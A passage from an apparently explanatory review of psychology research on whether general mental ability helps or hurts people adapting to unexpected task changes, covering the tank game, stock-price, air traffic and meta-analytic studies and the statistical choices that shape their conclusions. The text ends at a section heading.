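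If able people lose more because they have built up more specialized skill, as the fragile-skill argument claims, they should improve faster during practice. In the tank game, people improved by 0.80 points a trial more for each standard deviation of GMA, but the difference was not statistically significant. Three trials are too few to measure a learning rate precisely, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Able people already had most of their lead on the first trial. That lead may have come from skill they acquired within the trial, from general reasoning, or from earlier experience with similar games. The fragile-skill argument works only if it was mostly specialized skill, because general reasoning should be as useful against three tanks as against one.

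Lang and Bliese found no evidence that ability affects reacquisition adaptation, which is how quickly people relearn a changed task. This is only weak evidence that ability has no effect, because they estimated the rate of relearning from three trials after the change and compared it with a rate also based on three trials. The predicted scores rose by 2.2 points a trial after the change for the able player and by 1.6 for the less able player. If that difference is real, ability helps a little with relearning. If it is due to chance, the able players' lead would have stayed where the change left it. More trials after the change could have distinguished the two possibilities. The distinction would matter to an employer, whose staff work under new rules for months.

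The larger loss among able players is partly a failure to make projected gains. The able player's 13.0-point loss combines the 5.8 points by which her score fell with the 7.2 points she was projected to gain on the next trial. The less able player's score rose, so his 4.9-point loss consists entirely of projected gains he didn't make. Learning usually slows with practice, though, and if the able players were about to slow down more than the others, the model overstates how much more they lost. Measured from the last score, without a projection, the able player's result is still 6.5 points worse than the less able player's. The projection therefore affects the size of the difference more than its direction, although researchers who have reanalyzed and rescaled these data dispute whether the difference is due to ability at all.

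## The view that the apparent cost of ability is misread

Three years after Lang and Bliese published the tank game, Beier and Oswald (2012), in *Is cognitive ability a liability?*, questioned whether people of lower ability can outperform abler people in special environments, such as under time pressure, in front of people who are judging them, or when a task changes unpredictably. Several lines of experiments seemed to show that they can, which conflicts with more than a century of research in which abler people do better in education, at work and in everyday life. If lower ability were an advantage in these settings, employers and teachers would have reason to change how they select, train and teach people. Beier and Oswald reinterpret the experiments using established theories of mental resources and skill acquisition, and they conclude that ability remains an advantage.

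### Losing more and doing worse

Research on choking under pressure shows how ability came to look like a disadvantage. Sian Beilock and colleagues gave people arithmetic problems, then told each participant that a partner had already improved enough to win a reward for both of them, so the money now depended on the participant alone. They also filmed the participants and said that mathematics experts would analyze their performance. According to *Choking under pressure and working memory capacity*, only people with a high working memory capacity do worse under pressure on problems that place heavy demands on working memory. The Psychonomic Society's *If you're smart you won't stack the dishwasher* describes an experiment by Clément Belletier and colleagues in which the people with more capacity were also the ones who choked, even though the experimenter merely watched them work.

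Resource theories explain why abler people's performance can fall more under pressure, without treating ability as a handicap. They hold that attention is limited and that abler people have more of it. Demanding methods, such as keeping several intermediate results in mind, use a lot of attention, and so does worry. Abler people normally have enough attention for these methods, but under pressure worry uses some of it. DeCaro and Beilock (2010) describe people with less capacity as spreading their attention thinly over many aspects of a situation. Worry disrupts their performance less because they were not concentrating on a demanding method. Their results are steadier, but usually lower to begin with.

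In theories of skill acquisition, this explanation also applies to unexpected change because, as LePine argued, a change forces people out of a practiced routine and back to reasoning. Abler people should then lose more, because their routine was better, but still do better afterwards, because they have more attention to spare. Lang's estimates for the tank game fit this account, since the abler players lost more at the change but stayed well ahead.

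The tank game does not support the claim that less able people outperform more able people after a change. Lang and Bliese claimed only that more able people lose more performance at the moment of change, which is compatible with Beier and Oswald's conclusion. Similarly, a finding in the choking experiments that only the more able people got worse does not show whether they ended up performing worse than the others.

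The evidence for the theories is mixed. In research that Hambrick and colleagues reviewed, 263 players of the board game Go took reasoning tests and chose moves in unfamiliar positions. Better reasoners tended to choose better moves (an average correlation of .27), but among players at a similar level, reasoning was not significantly related to rank. Hambrick and colleagues suggest that in a real game a skilled player can steer toward familiar positions. A worker whose procedures change overnight cannot do that, so ability may matter more for her than for a Go player.

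Evidence from pianists is harder to reconcile with the idea that ability stops mattering once people have practiced. In another study in the same review, practice accounted for 45 percent of the variance in how well pianists sight-read music, and working memory capacity for a further 7.4 percent. Capacity helped pianists who had practiced a great deal about as much as it helped those who had practiced little. Neither study included a change of task, so both are only indirect evidence about adaptation.

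DeCaro and Beilock discuss an experiment in which people listened to a message in one ear and tried to ignore a message in the other ear that contained their own name. People with less working memory capacity were more likely to notice the name. This is a failure to shut out a distraction, but the same habit might give less able people an advantage in noticing an unannounced change outside the part of the task they are concentrating on, even if more able people are better at working out what to do about it.

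Beier and Oswald recommend that experiments include people with a wider range of ability and tasks with a wider range of difficulty. They also want researchers to measure personality and goals, and to study the strategies people use in complex settings. Finally, they call for better designs and statistical methods for studying adaptive performance, and for research on how best to train people for it.

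Neither Lang nor Bliese appears to have published a direct reply. Beier, Kell and Lang (2019) addressed a related dispute, over whether general or specific abilities matter more, and concluded that the importance of each depends largely on the outcome to be predicted. They were not writing about adaptation, but the apparent effect of ability in the tank game similarly depends on which outcome an analyst calculates from the scores.

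### Four analyses of the same scores

Lang's data allow four common analyses of how ability relates to adaptation. A result of .32, for example, means that a person one standard deviation higher in ability scored .32 standard deviations higher on the outcome.

| Analysis | Result for ability | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Average score after the change | .32 | Who performs better after the change |
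| Average score after the change, among people with the same average before it | .01 | Whether ability predicts anything that earlier performance does not |
| Change score (performance after the change minus performance before it) | −.10 | Who loses more points |
| Transition adaptation | −.12 | Who falls further below the projected learning line at the change |

An employer who is hiring strangers should look at the first result, because he knows only their test scores. Applicants with higher scores will, on average, do better after a change. The result doesn't show whether this is because they adapt well or because they were already better before it.

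The second result is the more useful one for a manager who already has a record of each worker's performance. Once the players' scores on the first three trials are known, their ability scores add almost nothing to a prediction of how they will do on the last three. Lang's estimates imply that one standard deviation of ability went with a lead of about 6.4 points before the change and 4.2 points after it. If ability adds nothing to what the earlier scores predict, players must on average have kept about two-thirds of whatever lead they had. An able player and a less able one who were both ten points above average before the change could both expect to be six or seven points above average afterwards. This helps to explain why abler players lost more, since they were more likely to have had high scores before the change.

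This result is the best evidence in the data for the view that the apparent cost of ability is misread, but it needs two qualifications. First, ability is one reason people did well before the change, so holding earlier performance constant removes much of the benefit of ability along with its cost. A coefficient of .01 therefore does not mean that ability is useless.

The other qualification favors Lang and Bliese. An average over three trials partly reflects luck. If a more able and a less able player have the same average, the more able one probably had somewhat worse luck and is slightly better than her score suggests. She should do a little better after the change even if ability has no effect on adaptation, so the coefficient should be slightly above zero. With a coefficient of .01, ability could therefore still cause a small loss.

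The third analysis subtracts earlier performance from later performance. More able players tended to lose more points, but the relationship is weak (a correlation of −.10). With 184 participants, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −.24 and .05, so this analysis alone does not establish that ability affects the loss.

The second and third analyses can disagree even when both are done correctly. In 1967 the statistician Frederic Lord imagined a university that weighed its students at the start and end of a year. The average weights of the men and the women did not change. One statistician subtracted each student's first weight from the second and found no difference between the sexes in average change. Another compared men and women who had started at the same weight and found that the men ended up heavier. This happened because a woman who weighed as much as an average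 man was unusually heavy for a woman, and her weight tended to move back toward the women's average.

In the tank game, subtracting scores compares able players as a group with less able players as a group. Holding the earlier average constant compares an able player with a less able player who did equally well earlier, and such pairs are unusual. McCormick and Bauer (2024) describe the debates over the two methods as "long and bitter." They also show mathematically how the results of related models are connected, which suggests that researchers should decide which comparison they want before choosing a method.

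Lang and Bliese rely on the fourth analysis, which measures only the first moment after the change and compares each player with his or her own projected score. It is well suited to finding out whose performance falls furthest below expectation right after a change, as a hospital might want to know. The relationship between ability and this transition loss is statistically clearer than the one for change scores (*p* = .006), but it is small. A player one standard deviation higher in ability had a loss only .12 of a standard deviation larger.

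### Points and standard deviations

Another problem with all four analyses is that a point may not mean the same thing before and after the change. *The Measurement of Change as the Study of the Rate of Change* explains that equal changes in test scores need not reflect equal changes in the underlying ability, especially for people near the lowest or highest possible score. The same problem arises when AI systems' benchmark scores fall.

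The invented trainees in the claims office show how much the scale can matter. At midday, Ana fell from 18 correct decisions to 14 and Ben from 12 to 10. A clerk who guessed would have got about six right, so Ana's advantage over guessing fell from 12 to 8 and Ben's from 6 to 4, a loss of one third for each.

The number of correct decisions is the better measure for the company, because each wrong decision costs it money whoever makes it. A psychologist who wants to know how much of their skill each trainee kept after the change might prefer the proportion. But proportions need a meaningful zero, and the tank game has none, because players could score below zero and a score of zero did not correspond to guessing or to having no skill.

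The usual alternative is to express differences in standard deviations, which measure how widely the players' scores are spread on each trial. The spread fell from 21.9 points on the last trial before the change to 14.1 on the first trial after it. The predicted gap between players one standard deviation above and below the mean in ability fell 45 percent, from 14.4 points to 7.9. Divided by the spread on each trial, the gap fell about 15 percent, from 0.66 to 0.56.

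Most of the narrowing therefore came from a smaller spread in everyone's scores. If able players had kept a lead of 0.66 standard deviations, the gap on the first trial after the change would have been about 9.3 points. So the smaller spread accounts for about 5 of the 6.5 points by which the gap shrank, leaving only about 1.4 attributable to ability.

The correlations between ability and scores were similar on all the trials, at .34, .39 and .31 before the change and .26, .31 and .27 after it. The fall from .31 to .26 at the change could easily be due to chance, since a correlation in a sample of this size is typically off by about .07. An analyst who looked only at the correlations would probably conclude that the change hardly affected how much ability mattered.

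Comparing scores in standard deviations instead of points can also mislead, though. If good players lost skill that worked only against one opponent, their scores would move closer to everyone else's, which would shrink the spread. Dividing by the smaller spread would then hide part of the loss the analyst wanted to measure.

Loss of skill among the able players alone cannot explain why the spread of scores narrowed. A correlation of .31 means that ability accounted for about 10 percent of the variance in scores just before the change, so removing every difference due to ability would have reduced the spread only from 21.9 points to about 20.8. The change must also have narrowed the differences between players of the same ability. Either the harder game left less room for good players to stand out, or good players of every level of ability lost specialized skill. A comparison group that played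 the harder version from the start would help to separate these possibilities, because the spread of its scores would show how much the harder game itself narrows the differences between players.

Changes in spread can also make ability look more important. In LePine's experiment with gradual failures, accuracy varied more after the communication link failed, and the abler teams' lead grew by half in standard deviations but roughly tripled in points. In both experiments the change in the lead looked larger in points, but it was an increase in LePine's and a decrease in Lang's. Part of the apparent conflict between the two therefore comes from their tasks, because scores spread out after the change in LePine's and moved closer together in Lang's.

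A measurement specialist would try to put both versions of a task on one scale. *The Measurement of Change as the Study of the Rate of Change* recommends models that estimate each person's ability separately from each item's difficulty. To link the two halves of the day at the claims office, the analyst would need some claims that have the same correct answer under both rules and could appear in both the morning and the afternoon. This would be harder for the tank game, because the number of opponents and the size of the map changed together and each trial produced a total score.

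### Relative and absolute change

The choice of scale is separate from the choice of starting point for measuring a loss. *Understanding Relative and Absolute Change in Discontinuous Growth Models*, a methods article by Bliese and Lang, covers the choice of starting point. Its approach applies to planned changes, such as those in experiments, and to unplanned ones, such as a natural disaster or an economic shock during a study.

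Relative coding, which Lang and Bliese used in 2009, measures the loss from the projected learning line. Absolute coding stops the skill acquisition counter at the change, so it measures the loss from the last score before the change, and its final coefficient is the rate of learning afterward. Converting from relative to absolute coding means adding the skill acquisition coefficient to the transition and reacquisition coefficients. For Lang's estimates, this gives the following results.

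| | Relative coding | Absolute coding |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate shift for a player of average ability | −8.93 | −2.55 |
| Later learning for a player of average ability | −4.49 | +1.89 |
| Extra shift per standard deviation of ability | −4.06 | −3.26 |
| Extra later learning per standard deviation of ability | −0.54 | +0.26 |

Both columns describe the same predicted scores. Preacher (2010) notes that two models that differ only in how they express their parameters fit the data equally well, so better fit cannot show that relative coding is right and absolute coding wrong. The significance tests can differ, however, because each coding tests a different hypothesis. Biesanz, Deeb-Sossa and colleagues (2004) show in *The Role of Coding Time in Estimating and Interpreting Growth Curve Models* that how researchers code time determines both the estimates and their margins of error. An absolute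 loss normally has a narrower margin of error than a relative one, because only the relative loss requires the analyst to project a learning line beyond the trials people played.

Relative coding suits a manager who wants to know how much output is lost to a change compared with carrying on as before. A manager who needs to know whether tomorrow's output will be lower than today's can use absolute coding, which doesn't assume that learning would have continued at the same rate.

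Neither coding measures how long people need to recover. Preacher and Hancock (2015), in *Meaningful Aspects of Change as Novel Random Coefficients*, show how to rewrite growth models so that a quantity of interest becomes a parameter, which researchers can relate to characteristics such as ability. In the tank game, a player one standard deviation above the mean would need about 2.7 more trials after the first changed trial to regain her last score from before the change, and an average player would need about 1.3. A player one standard deviation below the mean would have no drop in score to recover from.

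The able player looks slow to recover, but she was also trying to regain the highest score. Suppose every player has to score at least 8 points, about what the average player scored just before the change. The able player meets this standard on the first trial after the change and the average player by the third. At his predicted rate of improvement, the less able player would need until about the fifth trial, after the experiment ends. An employer with a minimum standard for acceptable work would therefore consider the able player the quickest to recover.

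### The conclusions that survive every measure

More able players scored higher before and after the change, in both points and standard deviations. The correlation between ability and performance was at least .26 on all six trials. The predicted score of a less able player never caught up with that of a more able one. Beier and Oswald's main conclusion therefore holds in the data that seemed to challenge it most directly.

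Ability was no more important after the change in the tank game than before it on any of these measures. This is evidence against the flexibility hypothesis for this kind of change, although the small drop in the correlations is just as consistent with ability mattering equally in both halves of the experiment.

The claim that abler people lose more holds only under some measures. The abler players' loss is clearly larger when measured from the last score or from the projected learning line. The difference is small enough to be chance when measured in standard deviations, and it disappears among players who had performed equally well before the change. The evidence supports the claim that abler people in this experiment had more points to lose and lost more of them, but not that ability itself makes people worse at handling change.

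Whether ability affects relearning is still unknown. The estimated effect is slightly negative under relative coding and slightly positive under absolute coding.

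## Which changes, goals and habits alter the effect of ability

Lang and Bliese studied one task with one change, and they did not say whether the players had a particular goal. *Fool Me Once, Shame on You; Fool Me Twice, Shame on Me* (Howe, 2014) changed a task twice and gave people different goals. Howe expected the performance of people with higher ability to drop more at the first change, as it had in Lang and Bliese's tank game, but it dropped less. The differences between the two experiments give some clues about when ability helps people adapt.

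### A stock price with a hidden formula

Howe had 261 university students estimate the stock prices of 270 imaginary companies. For each company, the screen showed scores for advertising, market share and revenue growth. A computer calculated the correct price from a weighted average of these scores and added a random error. The students had to work out the weights from experience. They had 20 seconds for each estimate and could see the scores and correct prices of the last four companies. The weights changed without warning after the 90th estimate and again after the 180th.

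| Weight in the correct price | Estimates 1–90 | Estimates 91–180 | Estimates 181–270 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 0 | .15 | .33 |
| Market share | .70 | .15 | .33 |
| Revenue growth | .30 | .70 | .33 |

The first change is much like the midday switch in the claims office, because the most important score became nearly irrelevant and another took its place. The second change made all three scores equally important.

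Howe told 82 of the students to do their best. He gave 86 a performance goal of getting within $7 of the correct price every time, and 93 a learning goal of finding and using seven effective strategies. At least a day earlier, all of them had taken a 30-question version of the Wonderlic, the ability test LePine used with his teams.

Howe subtracted the error in each estimate from 200, so a higher score is better, and averaged the scores in blocks of 15. He also scaled the prices so that a student who always answered $100 would score the same in all three periods. This avoids a problem with the tank game, where the spread of scores shrank by about a third when the task changed. In the stock task, the spread of the students' average scores barely changed (6.6, 6.3 and 6.3), so a one-dollar error was about equally significant throughout.

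Ability correlated with performance at .21 before the first change, .23 after it and .29 after the second. The flexibility hypothesis predicts a rise like this. But if ability had mattered equally in all three periods, about 16 percent of such experiments would show a gap at least as large as the one between .21 and .29.

### Loss at the first change

Howe used the same kind of growth model as Lang and Bliese, including the coding they had adopted to let learning slow with practice, and added terms for the second change. Among students told to do their best, those of average ability scored $7.6 below their projected learning line when the weights first changed. The loss was about $3.7 smaller for each additional standard deviation of ability (*p* = .01), though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from $0.9 to $6.5.

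In the analysis that Howe designed to match Lang and Bliese's, the standardized effect of ability on the transition was .12, compared with −.12 in the original.

Howe's estimates depend heavily on how the model extends the learning line past the change. Students in the do-your-best group improved quickly at first, but the average student had stopped improving by the last block before the change. The model still projects that she would have gained another $3.2 in the next block, because its correction for slowing down stops at the change. The projected gain is $5.2 for a student one standard deviation below the mean in ability, who had improved fastest at the start, and $1.1 for a student one standard deviation above it. Part of the less able student's larger estimated loss is therefore progress he was no longer making.

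Howe's coefficients also give the loss measured from the last score before the change, which doesn't need a projection. The table shows how much smaller this loss was for each additional standard deviation of ability.

| Goal | Measured from the projected learning line | Measured from the last score |
|---|---|---|
| Do your best | $3.7 | $1.6 |
| Learning goal | $2.1 | $0.3 |
| Performance goal | $0.3 to $0.4 | $0.3 to $0.4 |

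The abler students do not lose more in any group by either measure, so the tank game's pattern does not hold in general. But the evidence that they lose less is much weaker when the loss is measured from the last score. The difference is then large enough to matter in practice only in the do-your-best group, and Howe did not test whether it was larger than chance would produce.

The number of tests is another reason for caution. Howe tested 21 hypotheses about ability, personality and goals in about 50 separate tests, and the data supported none of the hypotheses. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would reach *p* = .01 is about 40 percent. The finding that people with higher ability lost less was also the opposite of his prediction, so it needs replication more than a predicted result would.

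### Settled routines and noisy feedback

Howe thinks the two experiments differ because the tank players had a chance to develop a routine and his students didn't. The tank players made 300 decisions before the change, with fixed rules and as much time as they liked. The students made 90 estimates against the clock, and the random error meant a good method could still produce a bad result. On some estimates, the error moved the price by more than 85 percent.

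Students with the performance goal had mastered little of the task. They came within $7 of the correct price 23 percent of the time. Someone who always answered $100 would have done so 13 percent of the time, and someone who knew the exact weights 36 percent of the time. One student wrote afterwards, "I felt like I was guessing."

This explanation fits the fragile-skill argument. If nobody has much of a routine to lose, spare mental capacity may be all that distinguishes able people from others after a change. It would also explain why ability helped in LePine's experiment, where the students had judged only 25 threats before the rules first changed. But the stock task and the tank game differ in many ways, so the amount of practice may not be what matters. Howe suggests comparing tasks with more and less random error. An experimenter could also change the weights after 90 estimates for some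 students and after 900 for others. If the fragile-skill argument is right, able students should lose more than less able ones only in the group that made 900 estimates.

Random error also makes a change harder to notice. An estimate may be $30 off because the weights have changed or only because the error was large. Howe tested whether abler people notice a change sooner, an idea LePine had found no support for. People usually slow down when feedback surprises them, so he assumed that a student had noticed a change when she first took unusually long over an estimate, compared with her times just before the change. By this measure, 59 percent of students noticed the first change within 15 estimates and 61 percent noticed the second. Abler students were not reliably quicker to notice either change.

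This test is too weak to show whether ability helps people notice a change. Howe set the limit so that about 5 percent of a student's ordinary estimates would count as unusually slow. Over 15 estimates, the chance of at least one slow estimate is 1 − .95^15, or 54 percent, even if nothing has changed. Most of the students who seemed to notice may therefore have paused for some other reason. On average, students did not take longer over their estimates after either change. A better test would ask students directly, for example by having them say every few minutes which score matters most.

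### Performance goals and learning goals

Average scores did not differ significantly between students told to do their best (175.8), those with a learning goal (175.2) and those with a performance goal (174.6). However, the type of goal did change how much ability mattered.

The clearest difference was in relearning after the first change. Among students with a learning goal, those with higher ability had a more favorable change in their rate of learning (*p* = .001), but ability had almost no effect among students with a performance goal. This difference between the groups was statistically significant (*p* = .02).

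Howe attributes this to the way people search for a method. A performance goal makes them constantly check whether they are close enough, so they adopt and abandon methods too quickly. On a task with many possible methods and noisy feedback, this wastes the mental capacity that would otherwise give able people an advantage. A learning goal encourages people to explore. LePine's results for learning-oriented and performance-oriented teams are consistent with this, although the goal did not alter the effect of ability in that study.

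But the result does not show that abler students with a learning goal relearned much faster, because reacquisition adaptation is measured relative to the earlier rate of learning. In the learning-goal group, a student one standard deviation above the mean in ability hardly improved from block to block in either period. A student one standard deviation below the mean was projected to gain $3.8 a block before the change and nothing after it. After the change, the two students' rates differed by only about $0.3 a block. As with Ana and Ben, the measure mostly reflects how quickly people were learning before the change.

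The learning goal may also have worked differently from how Howe intended. Students with this goal listed 6.1 strategies on average, compared with 2.5 for students told to do their best, but they wrote the list after the task, so some may have worked by feel and come up with the strategies afterwards. Students with a performance goal found their goal harder than students told to do their best found theirs, but students with a learning goal did not. The learning and performance goals therefore differed in difficulty as well as type.

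Howe (2019), in *General Mental Ability and Goal Type as Antecedents of Recurrent Adaptive Task Performance*, makes the stronger claim that performance goals cancel the effect of ability on adaptive performance by helping people of lower ability and holding back those of higher ability. With a learning goal or an instruction to do their best, people of higher ability mostly adapt better. The article also uses a stock-market exercise and may be based on the same students, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

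The choice of goal could therefore affect whom a manager puts on a changing job. Suppose the insurance company tells its clerks that they must get 20 of every 25 claims right. If Howe is correct, Ana's advantage over Ben after the change will be smaller than if they had been told to do their best, partly because Ana will do worse. The company may not get better work overall, because average performance in Howe's dissertation was about the same whatever the goal. The case for a learning goal is stronger if the company has already selected its staff for ability, since a performance goal would hold back the more able people.

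### Whether people learn to adapt

Most task-change experiments include only one change, but employees usually face a series of them. If people learn how to adapt, ability might matter less with each change, because everyone gets better at noticing that the rules have changed. Or it might matter more, because people with higher ability are quicker to learn how to adapt.

Howe's 2019 article and his dissertation differ on how goals alter the effect of ability after a second change. According to the article, the advantage of abler people is clearest after the second change, at least for those with a learning goal or an instruction to do their best. In the dissertation, a comparison of the do-your-best and performance-goal groups found no significant effect of ability on the loss at the second change or on relearning afterwards. A comparison of the do-your-best and learning-goal groups found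 that the link between ability and relearning after the second change was weaker with a learning goal (*p* = .03).

The second change in the dissertation is also an odd test of adaptation. After it, all three scores counted equally, so the best method was to average them. Many students reported using some form of averaging. A student who had averaged the scores from the start would have done poorly at first and well after the second change, without noticing that the task had changed. To find out whether people learn to adapt, an experimenter would need several changes of similar difficulty, given to different students in different orders.

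### Old rules that get in the way

In LePine's experiments, dependable people did worse after a change, possibly because they clung to old rules. Howe measured two parts of conscientiousness, industriousness and orderliness, and neither reliably predicted how much students lost at the first change or how they relearned. LePine's result may therefore depend on the task. Random errors in Howe's stock task could have kept even orderly students from settling on a rule they would then have to give up.

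A more direct way to study the problem is to tell people what to do with the old rules. In *Cognitive Control Strategies and Adaptive Performance in a Complex Work Task*, Niessen and Lang (2020) did this with an air traffic control simulation. Participants landed planes on two long and two short runways, following four rules. For example, planes with call signs beginning with B or K could use only the long runways. Participants landed 24 planes in each round, gaining 50 points for each plane and losing points for breaking rules and for crashes. Then the rules changed, and B and K planes could use only the runways running north to south.

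The first experiment had 66 working adults, who landed 240 planes under the old rules and 240 under the new ones. Before learning the new rules, half of them were told to forget the old rules and half to remember them. The second experiment had 105 university students, who landed 192 planes before the change and 192 after it. It used the same two instructions and a third, which was simply to learn the new rules.

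People told to remember the old rules adapted worse than people told to forget them. In both experiments, they broke about four more rules per round, measured from the last score before the change. Participants broke about seven rules per round on average after the change. In the second experiment, people told simply to learn the new rules broke 7.6 fewer per round than those told to remember the old ones. The gap between the groups did not close during the rest of the session. One table for the first experiment appears to swap the group labels, since the article's text and correlations both show the remembering group doing worse.

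In the second experiment, the remembering group also scored about 80 to 90 fewer points per round than the other two groups, out of a possible 1,200. The difference in the first experiment was similar in size but not statistically significant. Once the analysis allowed for the immediate loss, people did not differ reliably in how quickly they relearned in either experiment.

Telling people to forget the old rules did not reliably help more than telling them to learn the new ones. An employer therefore doesn't need to tell staff to forget a procedure, but telling them to keep it in mind may do harm. However, in a surprise test at the end of the first experiment, people told to remember recognized 3.3 of the four old rules on average, compared with 2.2 for those told to forget. A control room that may have to go back to its old system during a failure might reasonably accept more errors with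 the new one so that staff remember the old one.

These experiments isolate one reason why people adapt badly, which is that old rules interfere with new ones even when people know the old ones no longer apply. Niessen and Lang announced the change and tested people on the new rules before letting them continue, and anyone who made a mistake had to study the rules again. The remembering group's errors therefore can't be explained by slowness to notice the change or failure to work out the new rules. The participants had also practiced far more than the 25 problems in LePine's study, which makes the experiments more relevant to workers with established habits.

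Niessen and Lang did not measure general mental ability, so their experiments do not show whether able people suffer more from this interference. If the fragile-skill argument is right, they should, because their old routines are stronger. If theories of mental resources are right, they should suffer less, because people with more working memory should be better able to hold two sets of rules without mixing them up. A researcher could test both ideas by giving an ability test before the simulation. If able people lose more mainly because old rules intrude, an instruction to remember should hurt them more than others. If it hurts everyone equally, the able players' larger loss in the tank game must have some other cause, such as the greater number of opponents.

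### The features of the task and the kind of change

The tank game became more difficult, the stock task changed its weights and the air traffic simulation changed its rules, so each experiment paired a different task with a different kind of change. Walkowiak designed three experiments to study task features one at a time. The first tests whether general mental ability alters the effect of task complexity while people are acquiring a skill. This helps show whether able people build up a larger lead on complex tasks, as the fragile-skill argument requires. But the experiment has no unexpected change, so it cannot show whether able people lose more after one.

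Walkowiak's other two experiments do study unforeseen changes. One, set in air traffic control, varies task consistency, roughly how often the same situation calls for the same response. Consistency could help or hinder adaptation. People on a consistent task can build an efficient automatic routine, but the change may then disrupt them more. An inconsistent task forces people to keep thinking, so they may adjust more easily but perform worse before the change. The other experiment varies the complexity of the work environment.

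Automation is another reason to study the task as well as the person. Walkowiak points out that air traffic controllers may increasingly monitor a computer system instead of directing aircraft themselves, and would have to take over if it failed. Some evidence suggests that controllers find it much harder to detect conflicts between aircraft when they are only monitoring and traffic is dense. A controller who performs well while in charge may therefore do worse when she has to take over without warning. Existing studies of passive monitoring had not looked at unforeseen changes, so they could not show whether the same abilities predict success in both roles.

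Jundt tested whether cognitive ability mattered differently for each of the three kinds of change in the radar simulation. This is a better way to compare kinds of change than comparing the tank game with the stock task, because everyone in Jundt's study started from the same task.

However, the groups are too small to reveal modest differences in the effect of ability. With about 95 people in each, a correlation of .30 could plausibly reflect a true value anywhere from .10 to .47. The correlations in two groups would have to be about as far apart as .15 and .42 for a standard test to detect a difference. If ability helps somewhat more when people must read new cues than when they must reorder familiar actions, an experiment of this size would probably miss the difference.

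Jundt also gave some participants a metacognitive intervention, which encouraged them to plan, monitor their performance and evaluate their strategies. It resembles Howe's learning goal, but it prompts people during the task instead of asking for a number of strategies. Combining the intervention with an ability test could show whether able people already plan and monitor without help. If they do, the prompts should benefit less able people most. Jundt emphasizes results on detection, diagnosis and strategy, which support training people in these steps more directly than selecting people by ability.

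### Narrower abilities

The parts of general mental ability may affect adaptation differently. One experiment used the same four components as Lang and Bliese to study reaction time (the speed at which people perceive and process information) and cognitive flexibility (usually taken to mean the ability to switch between rules or ways of thinking). Faster people started with higher scores and acquired the skill differently from slower people, but speed did not significantly predict how people coped with the unexpected change.

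Surprisingly, people with greater cognitive flexibility made more errors immediately after the task changed. No ability significantly predicted relearning, and task complexity did not significantly alter the relationship between cognitive ability and performance.

The name of a test is therefore a poor guide to what it predicts. An employer hiring for an unpredictable job might choose a test of cognitive flexibility and, on this evidence, end up with people who make more mistakes in the first hours after a change. One possible explanation is that flexible people try several new approaches when the old one fails, which produces errors at first but may lead to a better method. Another is that tests of flexibility usually tell people when to switch, while in a task-change experiment they have to find out for themselves. The finding about errors does not favor either explanation, but a record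 of which strategies people tried after the change would help to decide between them.

The result for speed is easier to interpret. It fits the idea that processing speed helps people learn and carry out a task, while adapting to a change depends on something else. If so, a general ability score combines parts that matter before the change with parts that matter after it. Two people with the same score could then adapt quite differently, and two experiments with identical tasks but different ability tests could reach different conclusions about ability.

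## Whether the laboratory findings hold across studies and in jobs

Results on ability and adaptation differed across the threat simulation, the tank game and the stock task, each of which tested at most a few hundred people. Psychologists usually address such disagreements by pooling many studies in a meta-analysis. One exists for ability and adaptation, but how much it can resolve depends on what the pooled studies measured. Most task-change experiments also take place on a computer and last a few hours at most, so their results may not apply to someone who has done the same job for ten years.

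### A meta-analysis of ability and adaptation

In 2020 the psychologist Lukasz Stasielowicz published a meta-analysis of how cognitive ability relates to performance when people have to adapt. His public data, the *stasielowicz2020 dataset* (2022), contain 133 correlations between a measure of ability and a measure of adaptation. They come from only 47 independent samples, almost three per sample on average, for example because researchers gave two ability tests. Chance differences in who was sampled affect all the correlations from the same people, so the 133 correlations hold much less information than 133 separate studies would.

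The studies also differ a great deal in their participants and measures. Some tested students, and others tested employees or managers. Some measured adaptation with a video game or simulation. Others used a situational judgment test, which describes a problem at work and asks what the person would do, or had someone rate how well the person adapts. The ability measures include general tests, tests of narrower abilities, and college entrance exams or grades. Grades depend on diligence as well as ability, and in LePine's experiments orderly, dutiful people did worse after a change, so a study that uses grades could underestimate how much ability helps.

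In a later article, *Focus on Opportunities and Adaptive Performance*, Stasielowicz (2024) describes the average correlation between cognitive ability and adaptive performance as not negligible. He adds that its strength depended on how researchers had measured adaptive performance.

### Level and loss in a pooled correlation

A positive average correlation mostly shows who performs best after a change. It shows very little about whose performance drops least, because the drop also depends on how well people performed before.

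Suppose three companies each find a correlation of .30 between clerks' ability and their performance after a rule change. In each company, performance scores are as widely spread after the change as before, and the two sets of scores correlate at .60. The companies differ only in how strongly ability correlated with performance before the change.

| Company | Ability and performance before the change | Ability and performance after the change | Ability and the change in performance |
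|---|---|---|---|
| A | .20 | .30 | +.11 |
| B | .30 | .30 | 0 |
| C | .40 | .30 | −.11 |

Higher-ability clerks lose less performance than others in company A and more in company C, while ability makes no difference to the loss in company B. A meta-analysis that used only the post-change correlation from each company would record .30 for all three.

The public data file has no column for performance before the change, and none that shows whether a correlation refers to the level after the change, the loss or the rate of relearning. Results for these measures can differ greatly. In the tank game, ability correlated at .32 with the average score after the change but had a standardized effect of −.12 on transition adaptation. An average of those two numbers would measure neither relationship. Stasielowicz similarly writes in the 2024 article that the average score after a change does not capture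 the process of adapting.

Researchers could record two correlations between intelligence and performance for each sample in the same studies, one from before the task changed and one from after. The flexibility hypothesis predicts that the second is larger, and comparing them would test it on far more people than any single experiment has had. The correlations would not show who loses more points, because that also depends on the spread of scores.

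### Ratings and task scores

Ratings of adaptability and scores on a changing task can lead to different conclusions about the same people. In the 2024 study, Stasielowicz asked 258 adults how many opportunities they saw in their working future and how well they adapt at work. The participants then judged the prospects of 128 imaginary shares from a credit rating and a profit figure. Halfway through, he made the credit rating count for more than the profit without telling them.

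People who saw more opportunities rated themselves as more adaptable, both with other people and with new tasks. There was only weak evidence that they lost less accuracy when the share task changed. The estimated difference was 0.14 points of error for each point on the five-point opportunity scale, and it could plausibly be zero. Hopeful people may simply describe themselves more favorably. But the task may also have missed real differences in adaptability, because it tested one formula in a half-hour survey, while the questionnaire covered emergencies, new colleagues and foreign clients.

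Motivation shows a similar pattern. In another meta-analysis by Stasielowicz, people who wanted to learn or to show that they perform well rated themselves as more adaptable, but did not do substantially better on objective tasks. This is a reason to analyze ratings and objective tasks separately for ability too. Ability tests and computer simulations both present new problems on a screen, which may raise the correlation between them. A supervisor's rating also reflects how well she knows the worker and whether she likes him. An average over ratings and objective tasks would depend partly on how many studies used each.

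### Evidence from people at work

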